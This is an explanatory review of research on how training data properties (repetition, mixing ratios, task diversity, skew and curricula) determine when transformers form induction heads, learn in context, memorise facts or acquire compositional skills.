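For induction heads to form, reliability must be at least about 0.20 at a frequency of 0.5, about 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1, and about 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01. These thresholds are approximate, and some heads formed slightly below them. Reliability matters more than frequency. At a reliability of 0.1, heads never formed, however often tokens recurred. This makes sense because copying what came next last time is useful only if it is right often enough.

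The boundary doesn't carry over directly to ordinary text. In 64-token passages of the web text that the researchers used, frequency averages about 0.17 and reliability about 0.07, well below the boundary, yet models trained on such passages do form induction heads. This may be because the artificial text spreads repetition evenly over all tokens, whereas names and technical terms may account for much of the repetition in real text. Both averages are much higher in the Pile, the collection of text used to train the Pythia models, at about 0.35 for the same passage length. The researchers did not train otherwise identical models on different corpora to see whether the onset moved.

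Repetition may not be sufficient either. In fully synthetic text where each token was drawn independently of the one before, the prefix-matching score stayed low even when frequency and reliability were both 0.9, although other measures detected some copying. Near the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only if the text also had both a Zipfian distribution, in which a few tokens are very common and most are rare, and groups of tokens with similar uses.

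### Why longer contexts can speed up or slow down the heads

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about context length. Their simplified two-layer transformer receives N item-label pairs, followed by one of the items again, and must output that item's label. In their experiments, three parameters were enough to describe how the induction head forms. One controls the first layer's attention to the preceding item, another controls the second layer's matching, and the third controls how strongly the output uses the label that the second layer retrieves.

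The parts of an induction head develop in the reverse of the order in which the model uses them. As in the sparse-attention theory, attention is spread out at first, so with N item-label pairs, the correct label makes up only about 1/N of what the second layer returns. The output starts using it after a time proportional to N, and the second layer can then begin to learn matching. But the untrained first layer dilutes the information about which item goes with which label, so the learning signal for matching is proportional to 1/N², and this stage takes a time proportional to N². The first layer learns last, and quickly. Overall, doubling the number of pairs makes the head take about four times as long to emerge.

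The two results are compatible because a longer context changes training differently in each study. A language model predicts every token in its input, so doubling the context gives it twice as many predictions to learn from at each step, and more repeated pairs. The model that Muşat and colleagues studied predicts only the final label, so extra pairs only add distractors. Their theory also assumes that every step uses the exact average over all possible data, so a longer context cannot improve the step.

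The effect of context length also depends on whether training is measured in steps or tokens. In the formula from Aoyama and colleagues, doubling the context length cuts the number of steps before induction heads form by 35% but raises the number of tokens by 30%. Longer contexts therefore delay induction heads in language models too when training is measured in tokens.

Lengthening the context may also eventually stop reducing the number of steps. In the runs with three seeds, going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens cut the number of steps by only 11%. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that the difficulty of finding the right token in a long context eventually outweighs the other effects. In some of their runs, onset seemed to come later with very long contexts, but they haven't established the cause.

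### Bursty data and rare classes

Muşat and colleagues suggest that data in which related items cluster together might work like a shorter context. The claim that such "bursty" data promote in-context learning comes from Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained transformers on sequences of eight labeled handwritten characters, followed by a ninth for the model to label. Each class of character kept the same label throughout training.

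A model could therefore succeed either by finding a matching character in the sequence and copying its label, much as an induction head would, or by memorising the label of every class, which the researchers call in-weights learning. To tell these apart, they tested models on new classes with randomly assigned labels, where only the context helps, and on familiar classes that did not appear in the context, where only memory helps.

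In a bursty sequence, the class in question appeared three times among the eight examples. Adding more of these sequences to the training data made the model learn more from context and memorise less. Raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 and 12,800 had the same effect, since each class became rarer and harder to memorise. So did giving each class several labels, or using more varied images of each character. Architecture also mattered, as recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one element at a time, never did better than chance at in-context learning on the same kind of data.

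A large number of rare classes encourages in-context learning, and skew is useful mainly because it lets memorisation develop alongside it. People sometimes summarise this work as showing that bursty, skewed data produce in-context learning, which is misleading about skew. In a Zipfian distribution, the class of rank x appears with probability proportional to 1/x^α. With 12,800 classes, the ten most common make up about 29% of the data when α is 1 and about 94% when α is 2. With no skew, models learned from context and memorised nothing. As the skew increased, in-context learning declined and models memorised the common classes. At α = 1, roughly the value for natural languages, they did both.

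*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) has since derived the competition between context and memory mathematically for simplified transformers, including how it depends on the data.

### How in-context learning fades, and how to keep it

The first experiments stopped after about 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, ran similar experiments for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning peaked and then declined, even though every training sequence was bursty. The training loss kept falling, so a developer who monitored only the loss would not have noticed the decline.

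Adding layers didn't stop in-context learning from declining. More classes slowed the decline, and so did a moderate skew of α = 1, which also delayed the peak. With α = 2, in-context learning never appeared. The most effective remedy was L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameter values. At the right strength, it stopped the decline for as long as the experiments ran, but the models then did little or no in-weights learning. Singh and colleagues found that the penalty helped when applied only to the feed-forward layers, but not when applied only to the attention layers. Earlier work suggests that feed-forward layers store memorised information, so this result fits the idea that memorisation crowds out in-context learning.

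Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, looked inside a two-layer model during the change and found that it ends up relying only partly on memorisation. It remembers which label belongs to each class, but gives that label only if it appears in the context. To see which strategy the model was using, they swapped the two labels in the context. Early in training the model followed the swapped labels, and later it gave the label it had memorised.

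Both strategies use nearly the same second layer, but the first layer's heads switch from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. When the researchers put the final second layer into earlier checkpoints, the models behaved much as before, except at the very start of training.

This sharing helps in-context learning to appear in the first place. The researchers trained a model on data with labels that changed at random between sequences, so that only the context was useful, and the model got stuck on a long plateau. When they gave it the second layer from the ordinary run and kept that layer fixed, it learned quickly. A developer who tries to encourage in-context learning by removing every opportunity to memorise could therefore delay it.

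Singh and colleagues reasoned that in-context learning eventually gives way to a rival strategy because it has to match two different images of the same character, whereas the rival strategy matches a character to a fixed label. They therefore made the matching image in the context identical to the final one. In-context learning then persisted in the two-layer model. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer model, but that result is less conclusive because in-context learning hadn't fully faded there on the ordinary data either. The change removed variety only within each sequence. Each character still had 20 different images across the training data, and such variety helps in-context learning emerge.

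*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) offers another explanation for the fading. On this view, a model trained on a limited set of tasks is always moving towards memorising them. It passes near the general solution on the way because that solution is close to a simplified version of the memorised one. Fading would then not require two circuits to compete.

Neither study by Singh and colleagues trained a large language model, and ordinary text has many of the properties that delay fading. But there is some evidence that language models can lose other abilities during pretraining. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) reports that linguistic rules can emerge and then fade within a single training run, even though the data still contains evidence for them, and that editing the training text can affect which rules last. Induction heads can also weaken temporarily. In *How Depth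 Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), researchers added layers to a language model partway through training. Early additions disrupted prefix matching, but it recovered quickly.

Adding repetition to a language model's training data has drawbacks. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026), which studies models with a form of attention that needs less computation, found that training on copying tasks improved retrieval but made the models worse at ordinary language modelling when those tasks replaced the usual objective. To better balance the two, the researchers kept next-token prediction and copied some sentences to later points in otherwise ordinary text.

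## How data proportions decide whether a skill is learned at all

Induction heads never formed when too few training passages contained a repeated pair of tokens. Other skills have similar thresholds. A model can learn almost nothing from a source that makes up too small a share of the data mixture, even in a very long training run, but learn most of it when the share is slightly larger. The threshold also depends on model size, so a small model may not learn a skill that a large model learns from the same mixture.

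### A threshold in the mixing ratio

Most pretraining text comes from the web, and developers add small amounts of text that is denser in facts. Wikipedia, for example, supplied less than 0.1% of the tokens in OLMo 2's pretraining data. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies how much a model learns from such a small source. The researchers wrote biographies of imaginary people, giving each person a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and varied the wording of the sentences. They mixed the biographies into web text, trained Pythia-style models on the mixture, and tested whether the models could complete sentences about these facts, such as a person's birthplace. Because the facts are random, a model can only memorise them or guess, and guessing is right about 0.4% of the time.

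The mixing ratio is the share of training tokens that comes from the biographies. The table gives results for models with 70 million parameters trained for 32 billion tokens on a mixture containing 320,000 biographies. Each figure is an average over three random seeds.

| Mixing ratio | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | 27.5% |
| 0.40 | 40.4% |
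| 0.45 | 58.1% |

At a ratio of 0.2, the model trained on each biography about 200 times and still did no better than guessing. Models with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, recalled almost none of the facts at a ratio of 0.3 and about 80% at 0.4. Gu and colleagues saw the same pattern at 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, in shorter runs with far fewer biographies. They also saw it when they fixed the ratio and varied the model's size from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The loss on the biographies changed abruptly too, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the jump.

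Longer training barely helped the models below the threshold. At a ratio of 0.2, Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model for 16 times as long, so that it saw each biography about 3,000 times, and the 410-million-parameter model for four times as long, so that it saw each one about 200 times. Both still recalled almost nothing. At ratios above 0.4, the number of steps that the smaller model needed grew in proportion to 1/r, where r is the mixing ratio, so it needed about the same number of repetitions of each biography whatever the ratio. Below 0.4, it needed many more repetitions. At 0.25, it took over twice as many steps to recall 40% of the facts as predicted by an exponential curve fitted to the higher ratios. These experiments can't distinguish a model that will never learn the biographies from one that would take impractically long, though the difference hardly matters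 to a developer.

Batch size made little difference. Doubling it doubles how often a biography appears per step but not per token, so learning seems to depend on the biographies' share of tokens.

The threshold also applies to at least some skills that memorisation can't explain. Gu and colleagues took a collection of mathematical web pages, replaced every page containing the word "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope between two points, and mixed the collection into web text. As the model's size or the mixing ratio increased, accuracy on new slope problems jumped in the same way. At a ratio of 0.4, a model saw fewer than 5% of the possible problems but solved 60% of a random sample of them, so it must have learned a general procedure. In a second task, a model with 70 million parameters learned to find the largest of 30 numbers with 60% accuracy after seeing fewer than 3,500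 distinct examples.

### Why a model can leave out facts that would fit

The 70-million-parameter model learned nothing at a ratio of 0.2, even though it had more than enough capacity to store the biographies. One person's five facts amount to about 46 bits, so 320,000 biographies contain about 15 million bits. Earlier experiments that Gu and colleagues cite found that a language model can store about two bits per parameter, or 140 million bits for a model of this size. The biographies would have needed only about a tenth of that.

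Gu and colleagues explain this by treating a fully trained model as an ideal learner, one that reaches the lowest average loss possible with a capacity of M bits. Such a learner uses each bit where it reduces the loss most, much as someone packing a knapsack would choose the items with the most value per kilogram.

Let p be the probability that a prediction drawn at random from the biographies depends on one particular fact. Since biographies make up a share r of the mixture, that fact matters for a share rp of all predictions, and storing one bit of it lowers the average loss, measured in bits, by rp. Each further bit lowers the loss by the same amount until the model has stored all the facts. A model trained only on biographies would therefore learn more of them in direct proportion to its capacity, with no threshold.

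Web text is different because its most common patterns are worth much more than its rare ones. Gu and colleagues assume that a model with m bits devoted to web text has a loss on that text of

C + A × m^−α

C is the loss that would remain with unlimited capacity, A sets the size of the loss that capacity can remove, and α describes how quickly that removable loss shrinks as capacity grows. One more bit of capacity used for web text lowers the overall loss by (1 − r) × αA × m^−(α+1), which gets smaller as m grows.

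In a small model, even the last bit is worth more when spent on web text, so none goes to the biographies. They become worth learning when the two values are equal with the model's whole capacity spent on web text:

rp = (1 − r) × αA × M^−(α+1)

Beyond this point, all extra capacity goes to the biographies until the model has stored every one, because a bit spent on them keeps its value while a bit spent on web text would be worth less and less. This is why the change is abrupt. If r is small, 1 − r is close to 1, and since α and A are constants, the threshold for the mixing ratio is

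r ~ 1 / (p × M^(α+1))

where ~ means "is proportional to". The product rp is the frequency of a single fact in the whole mixture, so the same result gives a threshold frequency for each fact, proportional to 1/M^(α+1). A model should learn facts that are more common than this and leave out the rest.

The derivation assumes independent random facts. It applies to the slope task only by analogy, because a procedure for finding slopes may need few bits, and half of one may be useless.

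### How the threshold changes with model size

The exponent α+1 can be predicted from web text alone. Gu and colleagues measured how the loss on web text fell with model size and found an α of about 0.283, which implies an exponent of 1.283. They tested the prediction on 10,000 biographies that made up 1% of the mixture, some much more frequent than others. For each model size, they found the frequency below which recall dropped under 80%. This threshold fell with model size with an exponent of 1.152, reasonably close to the predicted 1.283.

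Suppose a model learns a source only if the source makes up at least 5% of the mixture. Doubling the model's size would divide that threshold by 2^1.283, or about 2.4, using the predicted exponent, and by 2^1.152, or about 2.2, using the measured one. The larger model would then need a share of about 2.1% or 2.3%, respectively. Making the model ten times as large would divide the original threshold by 14 to 19.

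The main experiments suggest a weaker effect. The 70-million-parameter model began to learn when each biography made up about one part in 1.1 million of the training tokens. For the 410-million-parameter model, the threshold was between one part in 3.2 million and one in 4.3 million. The threshold therefore fell three- or fourfold, whereas the two exponents imply a fall of about eight- or tenfold. The larger model may have had too little training, since near its threshold it was trained on each biography at most about 100 times, compared with about 300 for the smaller one. The formula doesn't allow for this because it describes a fully trained model.

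Some evidence also comes from finished models. Gu and colleagues asked the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families 14,000 questions about facts from Wikidata, using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often each fact appears in training data. Larger models could answer questions about less popular subjects. The minimum popularity required fell roughly as a power of model size, although the exponent differed between families. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) likewise describes factual recall with a single formula based on model size and topic frequency. But these patterns are too loose for precise forecasts. When Gu and colleagues used theirs in reverse to estimate the size of GPT-4, the 95% confidence interval ran from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters.

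### Crossing the threshold without raising the ratio

Raising the mixing ratio leaves a smaller share of the training mixture for other data. When Gu and colleagues raised it to 0.3 for the 410-million-parameter model, the model still didn't learn the biographies, and its average score on five standard language tests was 2.1 percentage points lower than when it was trained without them. A developer can instead increase p, how often each fact appears within its source, which also affects the threshold.

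The simplest way is to throw away some of the source at random. If the mixing ratio stays the same, each remaining biography appears more often. The table shows what happened at a ratio of 0.2 when Gu and colleagues kept only some of the 1.28 million biographies.

| Biographies kept | Share of training tokens for each | Facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 320,000 (25%) | one part in 1.6 million | 23.5% |
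| 640,000 (50%) | one part in 3.2 million | 37.5% |
| 720,000 (56%) | one part in 3.6 million | 39.8% |
| 800,000 (62.5%) | one part in 4 million | 1.2% |
| 1,280,000 (100%) | one part in 6.4 million | 0.4% |

The scores seem to count the discarded biographies too. If so, 23.5% is close to the most a model could recall after training on a quarter of the biographies. The sharp drop between 720,000 and 800,000 biographies is good evidence for a threshold frequency between one part in 3.6 million and one in 4 million. This agrees with the threshold Gu and colleagues found for the full set by raising the mixing ratio. Keeping 720,000 biographies lowered the score on the language tests by 1.1 points.

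Discarding data also helped with real text. Gu and colleagues collected the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies of about 275,000 people and had another model paraphrase each one ten times. They then continued training a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on a mixture with 10% biographies. Discarding a random half of the biographies quadrupled the number of birth dates the model learned.

Their other method keeps every biography and adds one-line restatements with a name, birth date and occupation. The mixing ratio stays the same, so the model sees the full biographies slightly less often. When the added lines were 10% as long as the original biographies, each fact appeared about twice as often and the model learned four times as many. At 30%, each fact appeared three times as often and the model learned about 20 times as many. Scores on the language tests hardly changed. However,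 the test of learned facts covered only birth dates, which the added lines state directly. Details that the added lines leave out appeared slightly less often, and the experiment doesn't show whether the model learned fewer of them.

Later work also supports training on fewer facts. Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026), in *Cram Less to Fit More*, found that pruning the training data improves memorisation. Talwar explains in a talk summary that a model recalls fewer facts than its capacity allows whenever the training data contain more than it can hold, and that the problem is worse when some facts are much more common than others. The proposed remedy uses the training loss to choose which examples to keep, so that the model is trained on fewer facts at more even frequencies.

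### What a small proxy model can miss

Training large models on many different mixtures would cost too much, so developers often compare mixtures on small proxy models first. This can be misleading if a source's share of the data is below the threshold the proxy needs to learn it. Doubling that share might make no visible difference, and the developer might reasonably drop the source as useless, even though a larger model might have learned most of it from the original mixture. The same problem affects safety tests on small models. It could also affect attempts to remove hazardous data, if what remains is too rare for a small model to learn but not for a large one.

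Proxy models often work well for other purposes. *Olmix* (2026) compared small models with billion-parameter models trained on the same mixtures. Proxies with at least 15 million parameters ranked the mixtures much as the large models did, with a correlation above 0.89, while the correlation for proxies with 1 million parameters was 0.73. This is consistent with the results on biographies, because a proxy can rank mixtures well by overall performance and still give no information about a skill it hasn't begun to learn. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) notes that very small proxy runs tend to become inaccurate for harder skills such as mathematics and code, and attributes this to insufficient training. Small models may also help developers plan the order of the data, as in *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control* (2026).

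### A threshold in the number of tasks

In-context learning emerges only when the number of distinct tasks in the training data passes a threshold. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers to predict numbers. Each task is a hidden set of eight weights. An input is eight random numbers, and the correct output is their weighted sum plus some noise. The model receives up to 16 inputs with their outputs, all from one task, and predicts each output from its input and the earlier pairs. The number of tasks was fixed before training, but the examples were always new.

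A model can memorise the training tasks and base its prediction on those that best fit the examples it has seen. This gives the lowest possible training loss. The model can instead estimate the weights from the examples alone by ridge regression, a standard statistical method that also works for new tasks.

With up to about 64 tasks, the models memorised them, and as the number grew they gradually got better at new tasks. To locate a threshold, Raventós and colleagues gave the models more examples of each task. The extra examples pushed the models towards memorising below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and towards ridge regression above it, even though memorising would have reduced the training loss further. A developer who adds data without adding new kinds of task can therefore make in-context learning worse.

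Larger models need more tasks. In a smaller transformer, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making that transformer deeper or wider raised it. Model size has the opposite effect on the mixing ratio. The difference makes sense because capacity helps a model to memorise, which a developer wants for biographies but not for these tasks. A penalty on large parameter values lowered the threshold but made the model's predictions less accurate.

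*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found the same shift from memorising to generalising in several other settings. Besides the number of tasks, it also matters how different they are from each other. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained 480 models, varying the number of tasks and the differences between them, measured as an angle. The models only memorised when there were too few tasks. With many similar tasks, they could handle new tasks of the same kind but not very different ones. To handle very different tasks, they needed training tasks that covered an angle of about 120 degrees, and adding layers didn't change this figure.

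It was unclear whether the threshold exists because a model runs out of room to memorise or because it learns the general method first. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* found evidence for both, at different numbers of tasks. In its experiments, each task is a different set of probabilities for moving between ten states, and the model predicts the next state in a sequence. A model can memorise these sets or build an induction circuit that works for any of them. The circuit takes about the same time to form however many tasks there are, but memorising takes longer with more tasks. Below about 94 tasks, the model memorises them first and the circuit never forms. Above that number, the circuit forms first, but the model eventually switches to memorising if it can hold all the tasks. It seems unable to hold them all only above roughly 7,000 tasks, a figure estimated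 by extrapolation.

The researchers tested the idea of a race between learning the circuit and memorising by changing the speed of each. Making the circuit slower to learn, without changing the architecture, roughly doubled the lower threshold. Helping the model to memorise, by giving it the identity of the task each sequence came from, raised that threshold tenfold. Near the threshold, the result depended on chance. Of 64 models trained on the same 94 tasks with different random seeds, some formed the circuit early and others never did.

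### What the capacity argument leaves out

The lower of those two thresholds depends on how fast a model learns, which is not a factor in the capacity argument. Under the ideal-learner theory, two training runs with the same mixture and model size should produce the same result.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, show that the timing of rare examples matters as well as their frequency. They trained OLMo models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text and added artificial tasks. In one task, the model compared two tokens by their places in a hidden ranking of 100. Only the larger models learned the tasks when they were rare, as the capacity argument predicts. Huang and colleagues also varied the spacing of the examples while keeping their overall frequency the same. Some models saw one example in every batch, and others saw 100 examples in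 every hundredth batch. The models with long gaps between examples learned the task less well.

Huang and colleagues argue that small models learn a little from each rare example and then lose it, because updates from common text change the same parameters before the next rare one arrives. A larger model can fit the common text well enough that those updates become weak, so it keeps what it learned and builds on it. Measurements of the updates support this. In a model with 20 million parameters, updates from ordinary text often overlapped with the direction that mattered for the comparison task, while in a model with a billion parameters they hardly did. A developer might therefore help a small model by spreading rare examples evenly through training, without changing the mixture. The experiments didn't cover models above 4 billion parameters or very long training runs, and Huang and colleagues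 present interference as one cause among several.

*The Cost of Compression* (2026) distinguishes an ideal learner from a real one. Seeing more facts need not harm an ideal learner, but in a real model, facts that have to share the same internal representations can interfere with each other.

Real data also mix arbitrary facts with general rules. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, show mathematically that the two compete for the same limited capacity, even if the model uses none of it to remember which examples it saw. In their experiments, adding facts that follow from rules didn't necessarily make models better at telling true arbitrary facts from false ones, though the competition affected larger models less. Too little capacity can also make a model accept falsehoods. If true statements are rare among plausible ones, a model that stores three nats (about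 4.3 bits) per fact and accepts every true statement must also accept at least 5% of the false ones.

Gu and colleagues assume that the source and the web text share no information, but much of what is in Wikipedia also appears elsewhere on the web, so a fact may appear much more often than the mixing ratio implies. They also expect jumps to be less obvious with varied sources, because facts and skills vary in difficulty and each can have its own threshold.

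## Ordering examples in small controlled experiments

The data mixture sets how much of each source a model sees, but a developer can also choose when the model sees it. Researchers call a deliberate order of examples or tasks a curriculum, and most curricula run from easy to hard. On several artificial tasks, order has a large effect. It can shorten a plateau in training and determine whether a model learns a general skill or only memorises its training examples. These tasks are unusual, though, because researchers know which part of the skill delays the rest and can choose early examples that teach it.

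### A plateau in learning facts

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a 44-million-parameter transformer on biographies of imaginary people, similar to those Gu and colleagues used. Each person had six random attributes, and each attribute could be phrased in 25 ways. For each person, the researchers kept five of these phrasings for testing, so the model couldn't succeed by remembering whole sentences. The standard run had 64,000 people and 16,000 steps of 128 biographies, so the model saw about 32 biographies of each person.

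The model learned in three phases. It quickly learned which answers were possible, such as which cities could be a birthplace. This brought its loss to about 6.8 per attribute, the lowest it could reach without knowing anything about individuals. The loss stayed there for a long time, then fell as the model began to link names to attributes. The plateau's length was nearly proportional to the number of people, which the researchers varied from 4,000 to 256,000. The same phases appeared in models with up to 400 million parameters and in a recurrent network.

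Part of the explanation may be statistical. A model has to train on several biographies of the same person to learn that the attributes belong to that person, and those biographies are further apart in the training data when it covers more people.

Attention also has to change. To complete "Ada Quill was born in", the model must fetch information from the position of the name. Early in training it gives the name little attention, so when it predicts the wrong city, the correction is spread over irrelevant words. To test whether this caused the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues saved copies of a model at different points in its training. They trained a new model from scratch, replacing its attention patterns throughout training with those a saved copy produced on the same text. When the patterns came from a copy saved after the plateau, the new model had no plateau.

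Attention patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage the model attends to words that show the type of attribute, such as "born in", which help it guess a plausible city but draw attention away from the name. Learning the easy part of the task therefore slows learning of the hard part at first.

The experiment's result matches what Gopalani and Hu found when they reused a trained attention layer, and extends their finding to a larger model and a task closer to language.

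### A few people first, then everyone

The attention circuit works for any name, so a model may not need to see everyone to build it. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by making some people appear more often than others in the training data, following a Zipfian distribution. A larger α makes the most frequent people more dominant. The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of the number of people. At higher values it grew longer again, probably because the model overfitted to the most frequent people.

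With 64,000 people and an α of 0.7, the most common tenth of them supply about half of the biographies. The model sees these people often enough to detect the link between names and attributes sooner, and the circuit it builds then helps with everyone else. But the rarest person appears about 10 times in the standard run instead of 32. The test weights everyone equally, so after the plateau, the rare people limit the score. The best fixed distribution balances these two effects, and it was more uneven when the run was shorter or there were more people, because the plateau then took up more of the training time.

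A schedule can avoid the compromise by changing the distribution during training. The researchers first trained the model on a small group of people, then on everyone equally. With 128,000 people and 16,000 steps, it recalled 94.92% of the attributes. In general, the schedule beat both the equal distribution and the best uneven one, most clearly when there were many people.

The schedule did more than concentrate training on people the model had time to learn. To check this, the researchers trained another model on only 83,000 people throughout. It recalled 97.72% of their attributes, but only 63.26% when scored on all 128,000 people. Most of these results come from one random seed per setting, although repeated runs of the basic experiment varied little. The researchers chose the size of the starting group and the time of the switch by trying many combinations. They suggest that a developer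 could instead switch when the plateau ends, but they didn't test this.

The schedule also depends on keeping the early people in the data. In another experiment, a model trained on 64,000 people split into groups, one group after another. Later groups were mostly easier to learn, as expected if the circuit carried over, but the model forgot earlier groups much faster than it learned new ones. Its attention patterns stayed fairly stable when new people arrived, and a small network without attention forgot in a similar way, so training on new people probably overwrote facts in the feed-forward layers. A model can thus keep a circuit from early training but lose the facts it used to build that circuit.

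### Why a long composition is hard to learn alone

Changing the number of people doesn't make any single fact harder. Other curricula start with problems that have fewer steps, and for one such task there is a proof that the short problems matter. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, studied a chain of lookups. Some of the lookup tables are in the input, and the others are hidden, so the model has to learn them during training. (A question might similarly mention a quarterback and the date of a football game, and leave the model to supply the fact that quarterbacks play football.)

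The chain has k pairs of tables, each with one hidden table followed by one visible table. Every table is a permutation of N items, meaning that it sends each item to a different item. The hidden tables never change, while the visible ones are random in every example. Here is a chain with two pairs and three items:

| Table | Item 1 becomes | Item 2 becomes | Item 3 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden table | 2 | 3 | 1 |
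| First visible table | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Second hidden table | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second visible table | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Starting from item 1, the first hidden table gives 2, the first visible table gives 3, the second hidden table gives 1, and the second visible table gives 2, which is the answer.

Suppose a model sees only the visible tables, the starting item and the answer, which is 2. The second visible table turns only item 1 into 2, so the second hidden table must have produced 1. If the first hidden table turns 1 into 1, the second must turn 1 into 1. If the first turns 1 into 2, the second must turn 3 into 1, and if the first turns 1 into 3, the second must turn 2 into 1. The example therefore rules out some combinations of hidden tables, but it doesn't rule out any single entry in the first one.

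An example with only the first pair is much more informative. It starts at 1 and has the answer 3. The visible table turns only item 2 into 3, so the hidden table must turn 1 into 2.

Gradient descent needs partial improvements to reduce the loss, and in a long chain they barely reduce it. Suppose there are five items and the model's guess at each hidden table is right for two of them. With one pair, the model answers correctly 40% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. With two pairs it is right 25% of the time, and with four pairs 20.3%. With 16 pairs, its advantage over random guessing is about two in ten billion, and detecting that by averaging over examples would take more than 10¹⁸ of them.

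Wang and colleagues proved a general version of this for statistical-query learners, which learn only from approximate averages over the data and are a common mathematical stand-in for gradient descent. If such a learner sees only chains of length k, either its computation or the number of examples must grow exponentially with k. With unlimited computation, roughly N × k examples are enough to determine the hidden tables, but a learner would have to search among all the combinations, about 2 × 10³³ with five items and 16 pairs.

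### How short chains supply the missing signal

Wang and colleagues prove that with short chains in the training data, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially. About k⁴N⁶ examples are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, where k is the length of the chain. Doubling k multiplies that number by 16, whereas it would square a requirement that grew exponentially with k.

The proof uses a transformer with log₂k + 1 layers, or five for a chain of 16 pairs. In the first stage of training, each example contains one pair, taken from any point in the chain, and the first layer learns the hidden tables. The next stage uses chains of two pairs. In the example above, the first layer already computes that the first pair turns 1 into 3 and the second turns 3 into 2. The second layer only has to learn to use the result of the first pair to find the right entry in the second. Each later layer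 joins two chains into one twice as long, going from two pairs to four, then eight, and so on.

The same guarantee holds without stages, when the model sees all the lengths mixed together from the start. As in the sparse-attention theory, an untrained layer spreads its attention evenly, so the layer above it has nothing to learn from. On the first training step only the first layer receives a useful signal, on the next step the second layer does, and so on up the network. The long chains do no harm before the network can learn from them, and it learns in the same order as it would with explicit stages.

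This guarantee applies to a simplified network. The researchers fixed the parts of the attention layers that copy information, gave each chain length its own output, and trained each attention layer with essentially one large step. They also tested a standard transformer on 100,000 examples. It learned chains of length four when the data also included chains of length one and two, but failed when all the examples had length four. Short chains therefore help an ordinary transformer, but this experiment didn't compare mixing the lengths with training on them in stages.

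Such a comparison gave a different result in a task closer to language. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on facts about 500 people and questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The models had to answer without writing out the intermediate steps. With 20 possible relations at each step, there were 16 million different four-step questions.

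A model trained only on four-step questions needed about 2 million of them. Mixing in two-step and three-step questions didn't reduce that number. When the researchers introduced the shorter questions first and kept them in the data afterwards, 100,000 four-step questions were enough. The mixed and ordered training runs used the same shorter questions and the same total number of training steps, so this is good evidence that the order itself mattered.

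The difficulty came from the number of combinations, as the theorem suggests. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation at each of the first two steps, the model could learn four-step questions from about 20,000 examples. They also found that the circuits for early steps formed in the first stages of the curriculum and that later stages built on them.

It is less clear why the mixture failed here when it works in the theory. One possible reason is that the researchers kept the number of shorter questions fixed, so adding four-step questions reduced their share of the mixture. Another is that a real transformer can start to memorise hard questions before it has learned the easier steps, while the higher layers of the idealised network can only learn after those steps are in place. The theorem shows that a mixture can replace explicit stages, but not that it usually will.

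### Adding rules one at a time

Memorisation was clearly the obstacle in a more recent experiment. In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to continue number sequences. Each new number is the remainder when a weighted sum of the previous two is divided by 127. If both weights are 1, a sequence starting 1, 2 continues 3, 5, 8. If the weights are 2 for the latest number and 3 for the one before it, it continues 7, 20, 61. Each sequence follows one rule from a fixed pool, and the model has to work out which.

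Identifying the rule was the hard part. When a label before each number gave the rule, a two-layer model learned 10 rules together and a four-layer model learned 20. Without labels, the two-layer model learned only two rules in ordinary joint training, and a deeper or wider model learned three. Chen and colleagues report a maximum of four rules for joint training, but every model in their separate four-rule experiment failed, including one with 12 layers. Those models predicted their training sequences accurately but did no better than chance on new ones.

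The researchers then started with two rules and added another whenever accuracy on new sequences reached 95%, keeping all the earlier rules in the training data. With this curriculum, a two-layer model learned five rules and a four-layer model learned ten, the largest number they tried. The four-layer model also needed fewer passes through the data than the two-layer one to learn the same number of rules.

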